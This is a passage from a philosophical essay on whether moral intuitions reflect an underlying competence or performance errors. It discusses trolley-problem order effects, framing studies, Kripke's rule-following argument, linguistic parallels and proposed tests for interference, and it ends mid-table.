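On the conflict explanation, the emotional reaction and the reasoning about numbers of lives both belong to the person's morality. Someone who thinks that moral competence consists in such reasoning will regard the emotional reaction as interference, while someone who puts the prohibition on killing first may say the same about the reasoning. The philosopher Stephen Stich went further than the conflict explanation in *Is Morality an Elegant Machine or a Kludge?* (2006), suggesting that morality may be a patchwork of separate mechanisms rather than a single well-designed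 system. A patchwork would give consistent verdicts only where its parts happened to agree.

If Anna's principles conflict, she should waver only when they collide. She should be steady about a nurse who breaks a promise for no reason, and about a nurse who can save five people without breaking one. Being calm and rested should not settle the hard case for her, since nothing is distorting her judgment. She should also still feel drawn to the verdict she did not give.

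The idea of construction comes from research on preferences. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, yet would demand a higher price to sell the second bet. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied such reversals, concluded that people often construct a preference as they answer rather than recall one they already have, and that the way they are asked affects what they construct. The experiments in *Moral preference reversals*, where people's ranking of two killings changed when they considered them side by side, follow the same model. They test procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking.

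In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman made the stronger claim that our moral intuitions are about descriptions, so in examples such as the disease problem there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort. Another of his examples comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked his students whether the tax relief for having children should be larger for the rich than for the poor. They said no. He then asked whether, if there were instead a surcharge for having no children, poor couples should pay as much of it as rich couples. They said no again. But the relief and the surcharge are two ways to describe the same difference in tax between couples with children and couples without. The students wanted this difference to be no larger for the rich than for the poor, and also larger for the rich than for the poor. Kahneman thought that people who see the contradiction find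 they have no further intuition to resolve it.

If people construct their verdicts, the verdicts should depend on features of the question that no moral principle mentions, such as whether it asks people to rate acts or rank them. Removing one such influence would not reveal a settled view, because there is none, and would only leave people open to others. Taken to the extreme, this suggests that almost anything could change a moral judgment. In a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, however, Knobe writes that more recent research shows that small changes in people's surroundings cannot radically shift their moral judgments, and that the effects psychologists once reported from holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk do not occur. Construction is therefore more plausible as an explanation of some hard cases than of moral judgment as a whole.

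### Asymmetric order effects

Lanteri and colleagues found that judging the footbridge case first lowers approval of turning the trolley, but judging the switch case first hardly changes what people think about pushing the man. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) found the same asymmetry when they reanalysed older data, then tested it in an experiment with 25 people in each order. Everyone judged five cases in which a railway employee could save three workers by causing one death. Half started with the footbridge case and moved in small steps through three intermediate cases to the switch case, and the other half saw the cases in reverse order. Participants rated whether the employee should act on a scale from 1 to 6.

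The footbridge case received an average rating of 2.16 in both orders. The switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected turning the trolley at the end. Of the 17 people who began by approving of turning the trolley in the other order, 11 had switched to disapproval by the time they reached the footbridge case. So people were more likely to keep their initial verdict as the cases changed if it was against acting.

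A separate group of students had judged only one case each, and their average for the switch case was 4.45. That average alone doesn't show that reading a case on its own is the right context for judging it. A defender of moral competence might still take it as the undistorted verdict and conclude that the footbridge case distorts people's judgment of the switch case.

In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) ran larger experiments in which each person judged only two cases. They also added a case we can call the rescue push. A trolley is heading for three people, whose bodies would stop it. Someone can push them off the track, but the trolley will then run on and kill a person further along. As in the footbridge case, a push saves three people and leads to one death, but here the death is not the means of saving them. The table gives average ratings on the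 same 1-to-6 scale.

| Case judged | Paired with | Average if read first | Average if read second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Footbridge | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Footbridge | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | Rescue push | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| Rescue push | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Footbridge | Rescue push | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Rescue push | Footbridge | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Switch, 1,000 lives | Footbridge, 1,000 lives | 4.94 | 3.66 |
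| Footbridge, 1,000 lives | Switch, 1,000 lives | 3.08 | 3.37 |

Only the two drops in the switch case after the footbridge case are clearly significant. The rise after the rescue push is borderline (p = 0.07). The asymmetry also appeared in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas, and it was at least as clear when a person read two stories about different dangers.

Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the order effect by the causal structure of the cases. Turning the trolley starts two separate chains of events, one leading to the rescue and one to the death, and a reader can attend to either. Pushing the man starts only one chain, in which his death comes before the rescue, so readers can't think through how the push saves people without thinking of his death. After the footbridge case, readers carry their attention to the death over to the switch case. In the reverse order, they can't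 carry over attention to the rescue alone, because the footbridge case has no separate chain leading to it. In a further experiment, participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Turning the trolley received 3.95 when it came first, but 3.13 after the footbridge case. Ratings of the push hardly changed.

Noise cannot account for these results. If people became careless by the second case, ratings of the footbridge case would also move towards the middle of the scale, but they did not change. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, ratings of the switch case fell from well above the midpoint of 3.5 to well below it, and carelessness would only have moved them towards the midpoint.

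Several forms of interference also fit the results badly. If people just wanted to stick to their first answer, approving of the switch should have made them more willing to approve of the push. If horror at the footbridge case lingered, it should have lowered ratings of the rescue push, but it did not. Horror might carry over only to cases that people feel neutral about, but Wiegmann and Waldmann also cite two studies in which the footbridge case engaged people's emotions no more than the switch case did.

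Schwitzgebel and Cushman proposed that people want to treat acts with the same outcomes alike, and that their strong intuition against pushing overrides their weaker intuition in favour of turning the trolley. The versions with 1,000 lives at stake test this idea, because ratings of the push moved close to the middle and ratings of the switch moved further from it. If stronger intuitions override weaker ones, the switch case should now have influenced the footbridge case, but the footbridge case still influenced the switch case. This is evidence against the proposal, though not decisive, because an average near the middle does not mean that individuals were unsure. Many participants may have been certain that pushing was wrong, and many others certain that it was right. The standard deviation for the push was 1.69, about what we would see if the ratings were spread evenly over all six points.

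People probably did not understand the switch case as a different question after the footbridge case. They did see it less as saving and more as killing, but both groups read that the act would save three people and kill one, and describing an act differently does not make it a different act. If they had taken the second question as a request to compare the two cases, turning the trolley should have looked better after the footbridge case, but it looked worse.

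Learning has more in its favour. The footbridge case could teach people that it isn't always right to sacrifice one person for several, and they could apply that lesson to the switch case. But the switch case could also teach them that it isn't always wrong, and they don't seem to apply that lesson to the footbridge case. The results for the rescue push also limit what they could have learned, because a general rule against causing a death to save more people would have counted against the rescue push too.

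The decisive test would be to have people who judged the switch case first judge it again after the footbridge case. If they had learned something, their ratings should fall to the level of those who read the cases in the other order. Wiegmann and Waldmann asked about each case only once, so their results don't show whether people learned anything. The nearest evidence is in Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), which reported that the order in which philosophers read such cases affected how likely they were to endorse the principle of double effect. They had all read the same cases by then, so the difference was due to order rather than content. But they had also already judged the cases, and may have picked a principle to match their verdicts.

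Conflict within the competence easily explains the main result. Turning the trolley is both a rescue and a killing, so one principle supports it and another counts against it, and the previous case can determine which prevails. This explanation also predicts that a suitable case could raise approval, as the rescue push may have done. The footbridge case with 1,000 lives is harder to explain this way, because people were quite evenly divided over the push, yet the switch case did not significantly change their ratings. A defender of the conflict explanation could borrow the idea about causal chains and say that people always take the principle against killing into account when the death is the means.

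Construction is a poor explanation of the two cases together, because verdicts on the footbridge case barely changed whatever came before them. It could still explain the verdicts on the switch case. People may have a settled view about pushing a man to his death but none about turning a trolley, so they form one on the spot, drawing on what they have just said. If so, the same person's judgments of two similar cases need different explanations.

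One form of interference also remains possible. Suppose Mikhail is right that people's competence permits turning the trolley. If the footbridge case makes readers neglect the chain of events that leads to the rescue, they apply their competence to an incomplete picture of the switch case, and their disapproval of turning the trolley is a performance error. If their principles conflict, they may have the whole picture and still be torn. An experimenter could ask people to trace both chains of events before they judge. If neglect was the cause, approval of turning the trolley after the footbridge case should rise to its level when the switch case comes first. If a conflict of principles was the cause, the order should still make a difference.

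## The charge that moral competence is identified circularly

The idea that the footbridge case distorts people's judgment of the switch case rests on the supposition that their competence permits turning the trolley. If it forbids turning the trolley, the people who made the error were those who read the switch case first and approved. To find out what the competence permits, researchers have to look at people's judgments, and they have to set the distorted ones aside first. Critics charge that this procedure is circular:

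1. Researchers infer what a person's moral competence contains from her undistorted judgments.
2. They count a judgment as undistorted only if it fits the competence they have proposed.
3. So when a judgment conflicts with the proposed competence, they count it as distorted and leave it out of the evidence.
4. So no judgment can count against the proposed competence.

Suppose one researcher proposes that Anna's competence puts promises first, and another proposes that it puts the number of lives first. The first dismisses Monday's verdict as an error, and the second dismisses Thursday's. Each can then report that all of Anna's undistorted judgments fit their own theory. Both could do the same with any further cases, whatever Anna said about them.

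The last two steps follow from the first two, so a defender of moral competence has to reject either the first or the second. The first is hard to reject because judgments are the main evidence available. The second is a claim about what researchers do, and not all of them do it. Someone applying Rawls's 1951 conditions can check whether a judge stood to gain from a verdict without a theory of what the verdict should have been.

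The second premise is also false of Mikhail's usual practice. He goes by the majority answer to each trolley problem, whether or not it fits the principle of double effect. The majority in the case of Ned was so narrow that a few different answers would have made it contradict the principle and count against his theory.

A problem arises when the majority answer changes with the order of the cases, as it did when Liao and colleagues tested a similar loop case. *A Linguistic Analogy*, an introduction to the debate, treats order effects as evidence against Mikhail, because he predicts that people identify the structure of a case correctly and apply their principles consistently. A defender could reply that one of the orders distorts people's judgment. But if he picks that order only because the other produces the majority answer that double effect predicts, the second premise is true of him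 after all.

### Where a competence ends

Alexander, Mallon and Weinberg (2010), in *Competence*, made a version of this charge against Knobe's work on the chairman who cares only about profit. In Knobe's original experiment, 82 percent of participants said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 77 percent said that he did not help it intentionally. If people's competence for judging intentions ignores morality and classifies both the harm and the help as unintentional, then 82 percent of those who read about the harm made a performance error. If moral considerations are part of the competence, as Knobe argued, then it produces those answers, and the answers of the other 18 percent need explaining.

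Asking the same people about both stories does not settle the matter. In a commentary printed with Knobe's article, Ulatowski and Johnson report an experiment of this kind in which two-thirds of participants departed from the usual pattern, calling either both side effects intentional or neither. Someone who believes in a purely factual competence could say that seeing the stories together helped these people overcome an error. Knobe's supporters could say that it made them want to look consistent, and that this wish interfered with their judgments.

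Knobe argued largely by elimination. Other researchers had proposed specific interfering factors, such as a desire to justify blaming the chairman, and he argued that the experiments went against their proposals. Alexander and colleagues object that showing where a competence ends requires a different sort of evidence. It could come from brain anatomy, if one system did a distinct job, or from an agreed account of the task, since we can tell what interferes with a capacity once we know what it is for. Without either, anyone who draws a line between the competence and the factors that interfere with it is merely stipulating where it falls.

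Their objection applies to moral competence too. In his reply to Hauser and colleagues, *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, Mallon nevertheless calls research into an innate moral endowment plausible and worthwhile.

Hauser and colleagues asked whether some kinds of brain damage disrupt moral competence but leave other forms of reasoning intact. If so, that would be good evidence that moral judgment depends on a distinct system, but it might not show what belongs to that system. For example, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, greatly weakens people's emotional responses. Knobe reports that patients with this damage answer some moral dilemmas very differently from other people. They may have lost part of their moral competence or something that interferes with everyone else's, and their brain scans and answers would look the same in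 either case.

To choose between these descriptions, we need an account of what moral judgment is for, and people disagree about that. If it is for settling conflicts of interest impartially, then Anna's anger about her friend's broken promise interferes with it. But if it is for making people keep their agreements, anger at those who break promises may be part of how it works.

Knobe accepted the criticism. In his reply, he stopped relying on the word "competence" and claimed instead that people have no separate, non-moral capacity that could decide by itself whether the chairman acted intentionally. On this view, the question of what people would say about the chairman if their moral views didn't interfere has no answer. This was enough for Knobe's purpose, but a defender of moral competence can't limit herself to a negative claim. She has to claim that Anna has a capacity that would yield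 a verdict on the nurse if nothing disturbed it, which is the kind of claim Knobe denied.

### Dispositions to make mistakes

Perhaps a person's dispositions could determine her competence. We would then look at how Anna would answer in all sorts of circumstances, not just the two answers she gave. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a reason to doubt this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about what makes it true that someone follows one rule rather than another.

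Kripke's main example is addition. A woman's disposition to answer with the sum is not enough to establish that she means addition by "plus", because she is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that she tends to forget to carry, so she says that 27 plus 35 is 52. There is a mathematical function, which Kripke called "skaddition", that matches addition except where she would go wrong, where its value is the answer she would give. Her dispositions fit skaddition perfectly but addition only roughly. We naturally say that she means addition and made a mistake, but in saying so we use our belief about which rule she follows to decide which of her dispositions to ignore.

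He saw that an appeal to competence would not help. We should disregard the woman's disposition to say 52 if she means addition, but not if she means skaddition. So we have to know what her competence is before we can say which of her answers depart from it.

The same problem arises for Anna. Suppose that she always sides with the first patient when she is rested and with the five when she is tired. One description is that her principles put promises first and that tiredness leads her into error. Another is that she follows the rule "Keep your promises unless you are tired", and never makes an error at all. The second rule sounds absurd, but the absurdity lies in thinking that a judge's tiredness could matter morally. It isn't something we can read off her dispositions. (Computer scientists have proved a similar result about machines that infer people's values from their choices.)

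Kripke found two difficulties with identifying errors as the answers people would give up if someone corrected them. First, some people persist in their mistakes however often others correct them. Second, if "correcting" someone means steering her towards the answer that fits her rule, we again need to know the rule first. If it just means contradicting her, suggestible people will give up right answers as well as wrong ones.

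Simon Blackburn replied in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that we should look at a wider range of dispositions, including people's dispositions to check and withdraw their own answers. The woman who says 52 may count out 27 beans and then 35 more, find that she has 62, and take back her first answer. If she had begun with 62, counting would have led her to keep it. We can describe this difference in how she treats the two answers without first deciding whether she means addition.

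A sceptic can ask why counting checks the sum rather than interfering with skaddition. Blackburn's reply may not satisfy someone who wants a complete account of what it is to follow a rule, but it identifies a difference between the two answers in the person's later behaviour, which a theory of performance errors badly needs. The slip about the keys counts as an error by this test because the speaker corrects it and doesn't change it back. If Anna would disown each of her verdicts on the day she gave the other, her wider dispositions favour neither.

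### Theory-dependence in linguistics

Mikhail's defence is that linguists are in the same position. He developed it in reply to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had objected to Rawls's comparison between morality and language. Nagel thought that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but that an act is not necessarily wrong just because ordinary people agree that it is. Mikhail answers that linguists also distinguish competence from performance rather than accepting whatever speakers agree on, and that where they draw the line depends partly on their theory of the grammar.

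Most speakers would reject the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" on first hearing, yet linguists usually classify it as grammatical. The shorter sentence "The mouse the cat bit died" is acceptable, so the grammar must allow a clause about the cat inside the phrase about the mouse. The same rule allows a clause about the dog inside the phrase about the cat. Linguists attribute the difficulty to memory, because a listener has to keep track of three nouns before reaching the first verb. They therefore rely on their theory of grammar over most speakers' judgment of this sentence.

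This is theory-dependence, and Mikhail is right that it need not be a fault. A theory can help to decide which judgments are errors without deciding it alone. In the example, the theory rests on people's judgments of many simpler sentences, which could have gone against it. The explanation from memory can also be tested separately. If it is right, the same facts should be easy to follow without the nesting, and they are: "The dog chased the cat that bit the mouse that died." People should also find sentences with deeper nesting harder to remember, and George Miller and Stephen Isard found in 1964 that they do. If their participants had remembered such sentences as easily as any others, linguists would have had to look for another explanation or change the grammar.

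Mikhail also holds that a theorist may draw the line between competence and performance first and look for empirical support later. Scientists in other fields do this too. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. He later tried the same explanation for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

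Le Verrier was entitled to propose Neptune and Vulcan before anyone had seen them, but not to keep counting Mercury's orbit as a success for Newton however long the search for Vulcan failed. Mikhail can likewise suppose that some trolley judgments are errors before he can say what caused them, but those judgments remain a problem for his theory until someone finds the cause. The comparison with linguistics shows that he may begin this way, but not that evidence of the cause exists in the moral case, where researchers have nothing as well understood as the way nested clauses strain memory.

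### Excuses that fit any result

Reflective equilibrium also adjusts principles and judgments to each other. Rawls modeled it on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's account of inductive inference. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman admitted that adjusting rules and inferences to each other is circular, but called the circle virtuous. We amend a rule if it has a result we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Since we can give up either the rule or the inference, the adjustment does not protect the rules from the evidence.

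Even when either a principle or a judgment can be given up, this is a better defence of Rawls than of Mikhail. A person in search of reflective equilibrium is deciding what to think. If Anna gives up Monday's verdict because it conflicts with a principle she finds compelling, she doesn't have to claim that her mind malfunctioned on Monday. A theory of moral competence, however, is about what was already in her mind that day. If a researcher adjusts his principles and her judgments until they agree, he has partly produced that agreement himself, and it may be weak evidence of what caused her to answer as she did.

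The same danger arises in a simpler case, when a scientist fits a straight line to ten points on a graph. If nine lie close to a line and the tenth is far away, she can reasonably suspect a faulty measurement. But if she may discard as many points as she likes, she can keep any two and draw a perfect line through them. Ten points contain 45 pairs, so she could defend up to 45 different lines, each with no remaining evidence against it.

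If she instead never discards a point, she can always find a curve that passes through all ten, however erratic the measurements are. Kripke's skaddition is like such a curve, and so is the rule that Anna should keep her promises unless she is tired. A researcher who never treats a judgment as a performance error will count every slip as part of the competence. But if he can dismiss any judgment that doesn't fit his theory, he can attribute whatever competence he likes.

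Sensible theorists compromise, looking for simple principles that require them to excuse few judgments as performance errors. But they cannot tell from the judgments alone how much added simplicity would justify excusing one more. In linguistics this seldom matters, because speakers agree on so many sentences that most reasonable trade-offs lead to similar grammars. On hard moral cases, a slightly different trade-off can reverse the verdict that a theorist attributes to people.

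An excuse should, above all, commit the theorist to predictions that can be tested. Knobe points out that if someone says only that "some kind of interfering factor" might explain a result, it is hard to know where to look for evidence. A theorist who blames haste has to expect it to have similar effects on other people and in other cases, including cases where this is inconvenient for her theory. Suppose she blames haste for verdicts against turning the trolley in the switch case. If hurried people turn out to approve of turning it more often than people who take their time, she should withdraw the excuse. If she would instead blame tiredness, and then the wording, her method can excuse any result.

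### The charity appeal and the injured stranger

Naming a factor that actually changes people's judgments is still not enough. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger describes two people who refuse to help. One receives a letter from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, saying that a gift of $100 will save about thirty children who would otherwise soon die. He throws it away. The other is driving a restored old car when he comes across a man who will lose his badly injured leg unless he gets to a hospital. The man's blood would ruin the leather seats, which would cost several thousand dollars to repair, so the driver leaves him at the roadside.

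Most people think that the driver behaved terribly and that the man who threw away the letter did nothing very wrong. Yet the man with the letter could have saved many lives for a small sum, whereas the driver would have had to spend far more to save one leg. Unger concludes that our reaction to the letter is the distorted one. He thinks our basic moral values condemn both men, but we judge the man who threw away the letter too leniently because the children's need is not conspicuous to us and because helping a few of them seems futile when so many others will remain in need.

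Another theorist could reverse this argument. She might hold that the principles making up our competence require little of us towards strangers, and that we apply them correctly when we judge the man with the letter. On her view, the injured man's blood and pleading upset us in the roadside case, so we condemn the driver more harshly than our principles would justify. She and Unger can both appeal to the fact that a need affects us more when it is in front of us, but he concludes that we are too lenient about the letter, while she concludes that we are too severe about the driver.

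A third possibility is what Unger calls Preservationism, the view that our reactions to particular cases generally reflect our basic values quite well. If so, both judgments may come directly from a competence that requires us to rescue people we encounter, but not to answer every appeal from far away. A Preservationist doesn't have to treat either judgment as a performance error, but she does need to explain why our principles would draw this distinction.

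If an experiment made the children's need more vivid and found that people became less forgiving, the result would fit all three views. Unger would say the added vividness removed a distortion, his opponent would say it introduced one, and the Preservationist would say it changed a feature of the case that the competence responds to.

The fact that a child's death is no less terrible for being out of sight does not show that Unger is right. It bears on what ought to count, whereas the dispute is about what our competence does count. A competence can contain bad principles, like those of the man who gives no weight to anyone outside his clan. Someone who infers that vividness lies outside our competence because it ought not to matter has therefore assumed that our competence is right about vividness. Unger could point out that people profess to care more about lives than about car seats, but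 that is only an express principle. He needs evidence that vividness interferes with people's principles, and the fact that it leads them to verdicts he rejects is not such evidence.

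## Finding independent evidence that something interfered

Linguists have the kind of evidence that Unger needs, at least for some sentences. Few people can make sense of "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" when they hear it, but most can with time and a pencil. They cross out "the dog chased", which only identifies the cat, and get "The mouse the cat bit died". Then they cross out "the cat bit" and get "The mouse died". Crossing out words saves them from having to keep three nouns in mind at once, but it doesn't teach them any new rule of English. Paper helps in much the same way when someone who can multiply small numbers in her head has to multiply large ones.

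Psychologists can also measure memory without asking anyone about grammar. In one test, people read unrelated sentences aloud, then try to recall the last word of each. King and Just (1991), in *Individual Differences in Syntactic Processing*, found that people with low scores on this test had more trouble than others with sentences such as "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", which has only one nested clause. Other psychologists doubt that we use the same kind of memory to parse sentences as to recall lists of words. They disagree about which memory limit is responsible, and further measurements can help to settle this.

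Limited memory can also make an ungrammatical sentence sound fine. Many readers accept "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" until they ask what the maid did. The sentence has three subjects but only two verbs, because something like "was cleaning every week" is missing after "sent over". Edward Gibson and James Thomas proposed that readers with too much to remember forget that "the maid" still needs a verb. In *Memory Limitations and Structural Forgetting* (1999), they reported that participants rated such sentences no worse than the grammatical versions.

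"More people have been to Russia than I have" also sounds fine at first, yet nobody can say what it means. Linguists still disagree about why it sounds acceptable, but they are confident that it is ungrammatical, because people who think about it for a moment give up their first impression and don't return to it.

### Four tests for a performance explanation

These examples suggest four questions to ask about any factor that someone blames for a performance error:

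- Can researchers measure the factor without relying on the judgment it may have distorted?
- Does it explain anything besides that judgment?
- Does it predict, before anyone has answered, which way the judgment will go wrong?
- Do conflicting judgments converge when researchers remove it?

For nested clauses, the answer is yes to all four. For the sentence about Russia, only convergence is clear so far.

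The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey defended a version of the second requirement in *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995), which concerns scientific laws that hold only "other things being equal". Such a law risks being empty, because it might mean only that it holds except when it doesn't. Pietroski and Rey answered that it has content as long as each exception is due to an independent factor, one that also explains something other than the exception. A defender of moral competence relies on such a law when she says that people judge as their principles require, other things being equal. By this standard, she may blame Anna's anger for a verdict only if the anger also explains something else, such as why Anna snapped at a colleague that morning.

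John Earman and John Roberts objected in 1999 that this condition is too easy to meet. Their example is the supposed law that spheres conduct electricity, other things being equal. A wooden ball does not conduct electricity, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains why it floats and burns. Every other exception has a similar explanation, so the supposed law meets the condition even though it is not a law.

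The same trick works for moral competence. Suppose someone claims that Anna's competence would lead her to condemn every nurse whose name begins with M. Whenever she approves of something Nurse Miller does, some brain state explains her approval, and that state also explains other things about her. The condition therefore rules out excuses that a theorist invents for a single judgment, but it can't establish what a competence contains. To make the claim about names credible, its defender would also have to predict when Anna will approve of Nurse Miller and show that Anna condemns her once the interference is gone.

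### Self-interest in a lawsuit

Self-interest, which Rawls already wanted to exclude, does well on these tests. George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave participants the documents from a real lawsuit in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one participant played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. Each participant also privately wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. In the first experiment, published in 1993, the motorcyclists' figures averaged about $18,000 higher than the drivers'.

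*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) varied when participants learned which side they were on. When they learned this before reading the documents, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, only 6 percent failed, and the two sides' predictions of the judge's award were much closer together.

The experimenters assigned the interests, so they didn't have to infer them from the verdicts. Self-interest also explains how people bargain, and it predicts who will want the higher figure. Finally, the two sides came closer together when they read the documents without knowing what they stood to gain. This is good evidence of interference, although the participants had never heard of the motorcyclist and so can hardly have had a verdict about him already. It shows that whatever people use to judge fairness gives more similar results when self-interest doesn't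 influence how they read the facts.

### Philosophers and trolleys

Inexperience is an obvious possible explanation when the order or wording of cases changes a verdict. Most participants in these experiments have never thought about runaway trolleys. Some philosophers have therefore argued that the results are weak evidence about philosophers' own intuitions, which they regard as expert. If they are right, order and wording should affect philosophers' verdicts less than other people's.

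*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' moral judgments too. According to In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here*, the study compared 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. Among the non-academics, 53 percent rated turning the trolley and pushing the man as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, and 68 percent when the push case came first. The figures were 54 and 73 percent among philosophers, and 50 and 75 percent among those with a PhD and a background in ethics. Order had similar effects on cases about luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and on cases about acts and omissions.

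Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. The 497 philosophers and 921 other participants all had graduate degrees. They rated the switch case and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The other case was a push for some participants and a "drop" for the rest, in which pulling a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The experimenters asked half the participants to reflect on arguments for both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before the question appeared. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the others.

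The switch case received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The effect of order was no smaller among philosophers, although the study had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small difference. It was also no smaller after reflection, or among the 40 percent of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26 to 56 percent when the switch case came second. The rise was larger than among other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

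Expertise may be the wrong thing to test, however. Linguists also stumble over nested clauses when they hear them, because training in linguistics does not improve memory. Philosophers could likewise share whatever interferes with other people's verdicts. The results on reflection are more damaging. A linguist with a pencil and a minute can work out the sentence about the mouse, but philosophers who spent more than a minute on a trolley case still showed the order effect. Longer reflection might have helped, but anyone who claims this would need to show it.

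Reflection did change people's judgments. Only 39 percent of those told to reflect rated the two cases equally, compared with 54 percent of the others. Reflection made people more likely to distinguish the cases in both orders, but the difference between the orders remained.

In other cases, philosophers may have an advantage. In a large online study, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers being saved, others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly changed laypeople's views on whether Carl should make the noise, but not philosophers'. In a version of the disease problem,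 the framing changed both groups' answers.

Across all five scenarios the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the result for the shark would not stay significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. They still expect it to hold up, but say that nobody can tell without testing where philosophers will do better. A scenario designed to show that people judge their own acts differently from other people's had no significant effect on either group, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding about "you" and "John".

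### Haste and distraction

According to Greene's dual-process theory, reasoning about how many lives an act would save takes effort, so people in a hurry should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Someone who thinks moral competence consists in such reasoning could then dismiss these hurried refusals as performance errors.

Experimenters can test this by setting a deadline, having people memorize a pattern of dots while they judge, tiring them out beforehand, or telling them to think carefully. They can also check whether the treatment worked, for example by timing the answers. Its effects extend well beyond moral judgment, since a person who is memorizing dots will do worse at many tasks. Haste and distraction therefore do well on the first two tests.

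Studies that vary people's opportunity to deliberate give little support to the direction of effect that Greene's theory predicts. A meta-analysis of 68 such studies, with 14,003 participants, found that people with more opportunity to deliberate were more willing to sacrifice one person for several by only 0.06 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). In studies that used only dilemmas about direct physical harm, like pushing the man, the difference was 0.03. Small studies with results against the theory were also suspiciously rare, and a standard correction for this reduced the overall figure to −0.02. Some groups of studies did show a small but significant difference in the predicted direction. It was 0.11 in studies that confirmed their treatment worked, and 0.15 both in studies of students and in studies from Europe, though the theory gives no reason to expect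 a larger effect among students or Europeans.

Limited reasoning ability doesn't seem to be the cause either. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no association between intelligence and willingness to sacrifice in three studies with 675 participants (r = −0.02).

Haste could have large effects on individuals even when its average effect is near zero. The results of the 68 studies varied far more than chance would explain, and haste may push some people towards sacrifice and others away from it. But a theorist who believes this can't use haste to explain why Anna sided with the five on Monday unless the theorist can say in advance what kind of person haste pushes in that direction.

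### Both wordings together

If a description misleads people, showing them the other description as well should help. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky reported that people were typically puzzled when confronted with their conflicting answers to problems like the one about the disease. After rereading both versions, they still wanted to play safe when the question was about saving lives and to gamble when it was about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent. The paper presents this as a general observation, without figures.

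Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed each participant both wordings, one after the other, in scenarios about different disasters. For example, someone who had read about saving people from a disease would next read about people dying after a nuclear meltdown. In the first scenario, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble if they read about deaths, but only 32 percent did if they read about lives saved. Among other participants, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. In the second scenario, answers to both wordings were closer to an even split, and the reported odds ratios imply that the difference between the wordings had almost disappeared.

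The same odds ratios imply that at least a fifth of the philosophers in each group changed their choice to suit the wording of the second version. Among those who first read about lives saved, the share choosing the gamble rose from 32 percent to roughly 55 percent when they then read about deaths. Among those who first read about deaths, it fell from 79 percent to about the same level when they then read about lives saved. This apparent convergence probably occurred because other philosophers stuck to their first answer.

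People who answer consistently across the two wordings may still have been influenced by the wording. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir studied people who enjoy thinking hard. The first wording influenced them as much as it influenced other people, but they were more likely to make the same choice when they read the second, so their consistent answers still reflected whichever wording they had read first.

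One explanation of the disease problem nevertheless does well on three of the tests. Kahneman and Tversky held that people take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. Researchers can measure this tendency with bets for money, it explains many financial choices, and it predicts that people will choose the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths. But if people who see both wordings still stand by both answers, there is no sign that either answer departs from their competence. Their attitude to losses may be part of how they value lives.

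### Which explanations pass

Wiegmann and Waldmann's explanation of the switch case, that readers neglect the rescue after reading the footbridge case, also has some support. It correctly implies that disapproval of turning the trolley should rise after the footbridge case but not after the rescue push. But they measured attention by whether participants saw the act as killing or saving, which is itself close to a moral judgment. No one has yet shown that approval recovers when readers trace both chains of events before they judge.

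| Explanation | Measured separately | Explains other facts | Predicts direction | Removal brings convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limits (nested clauses) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
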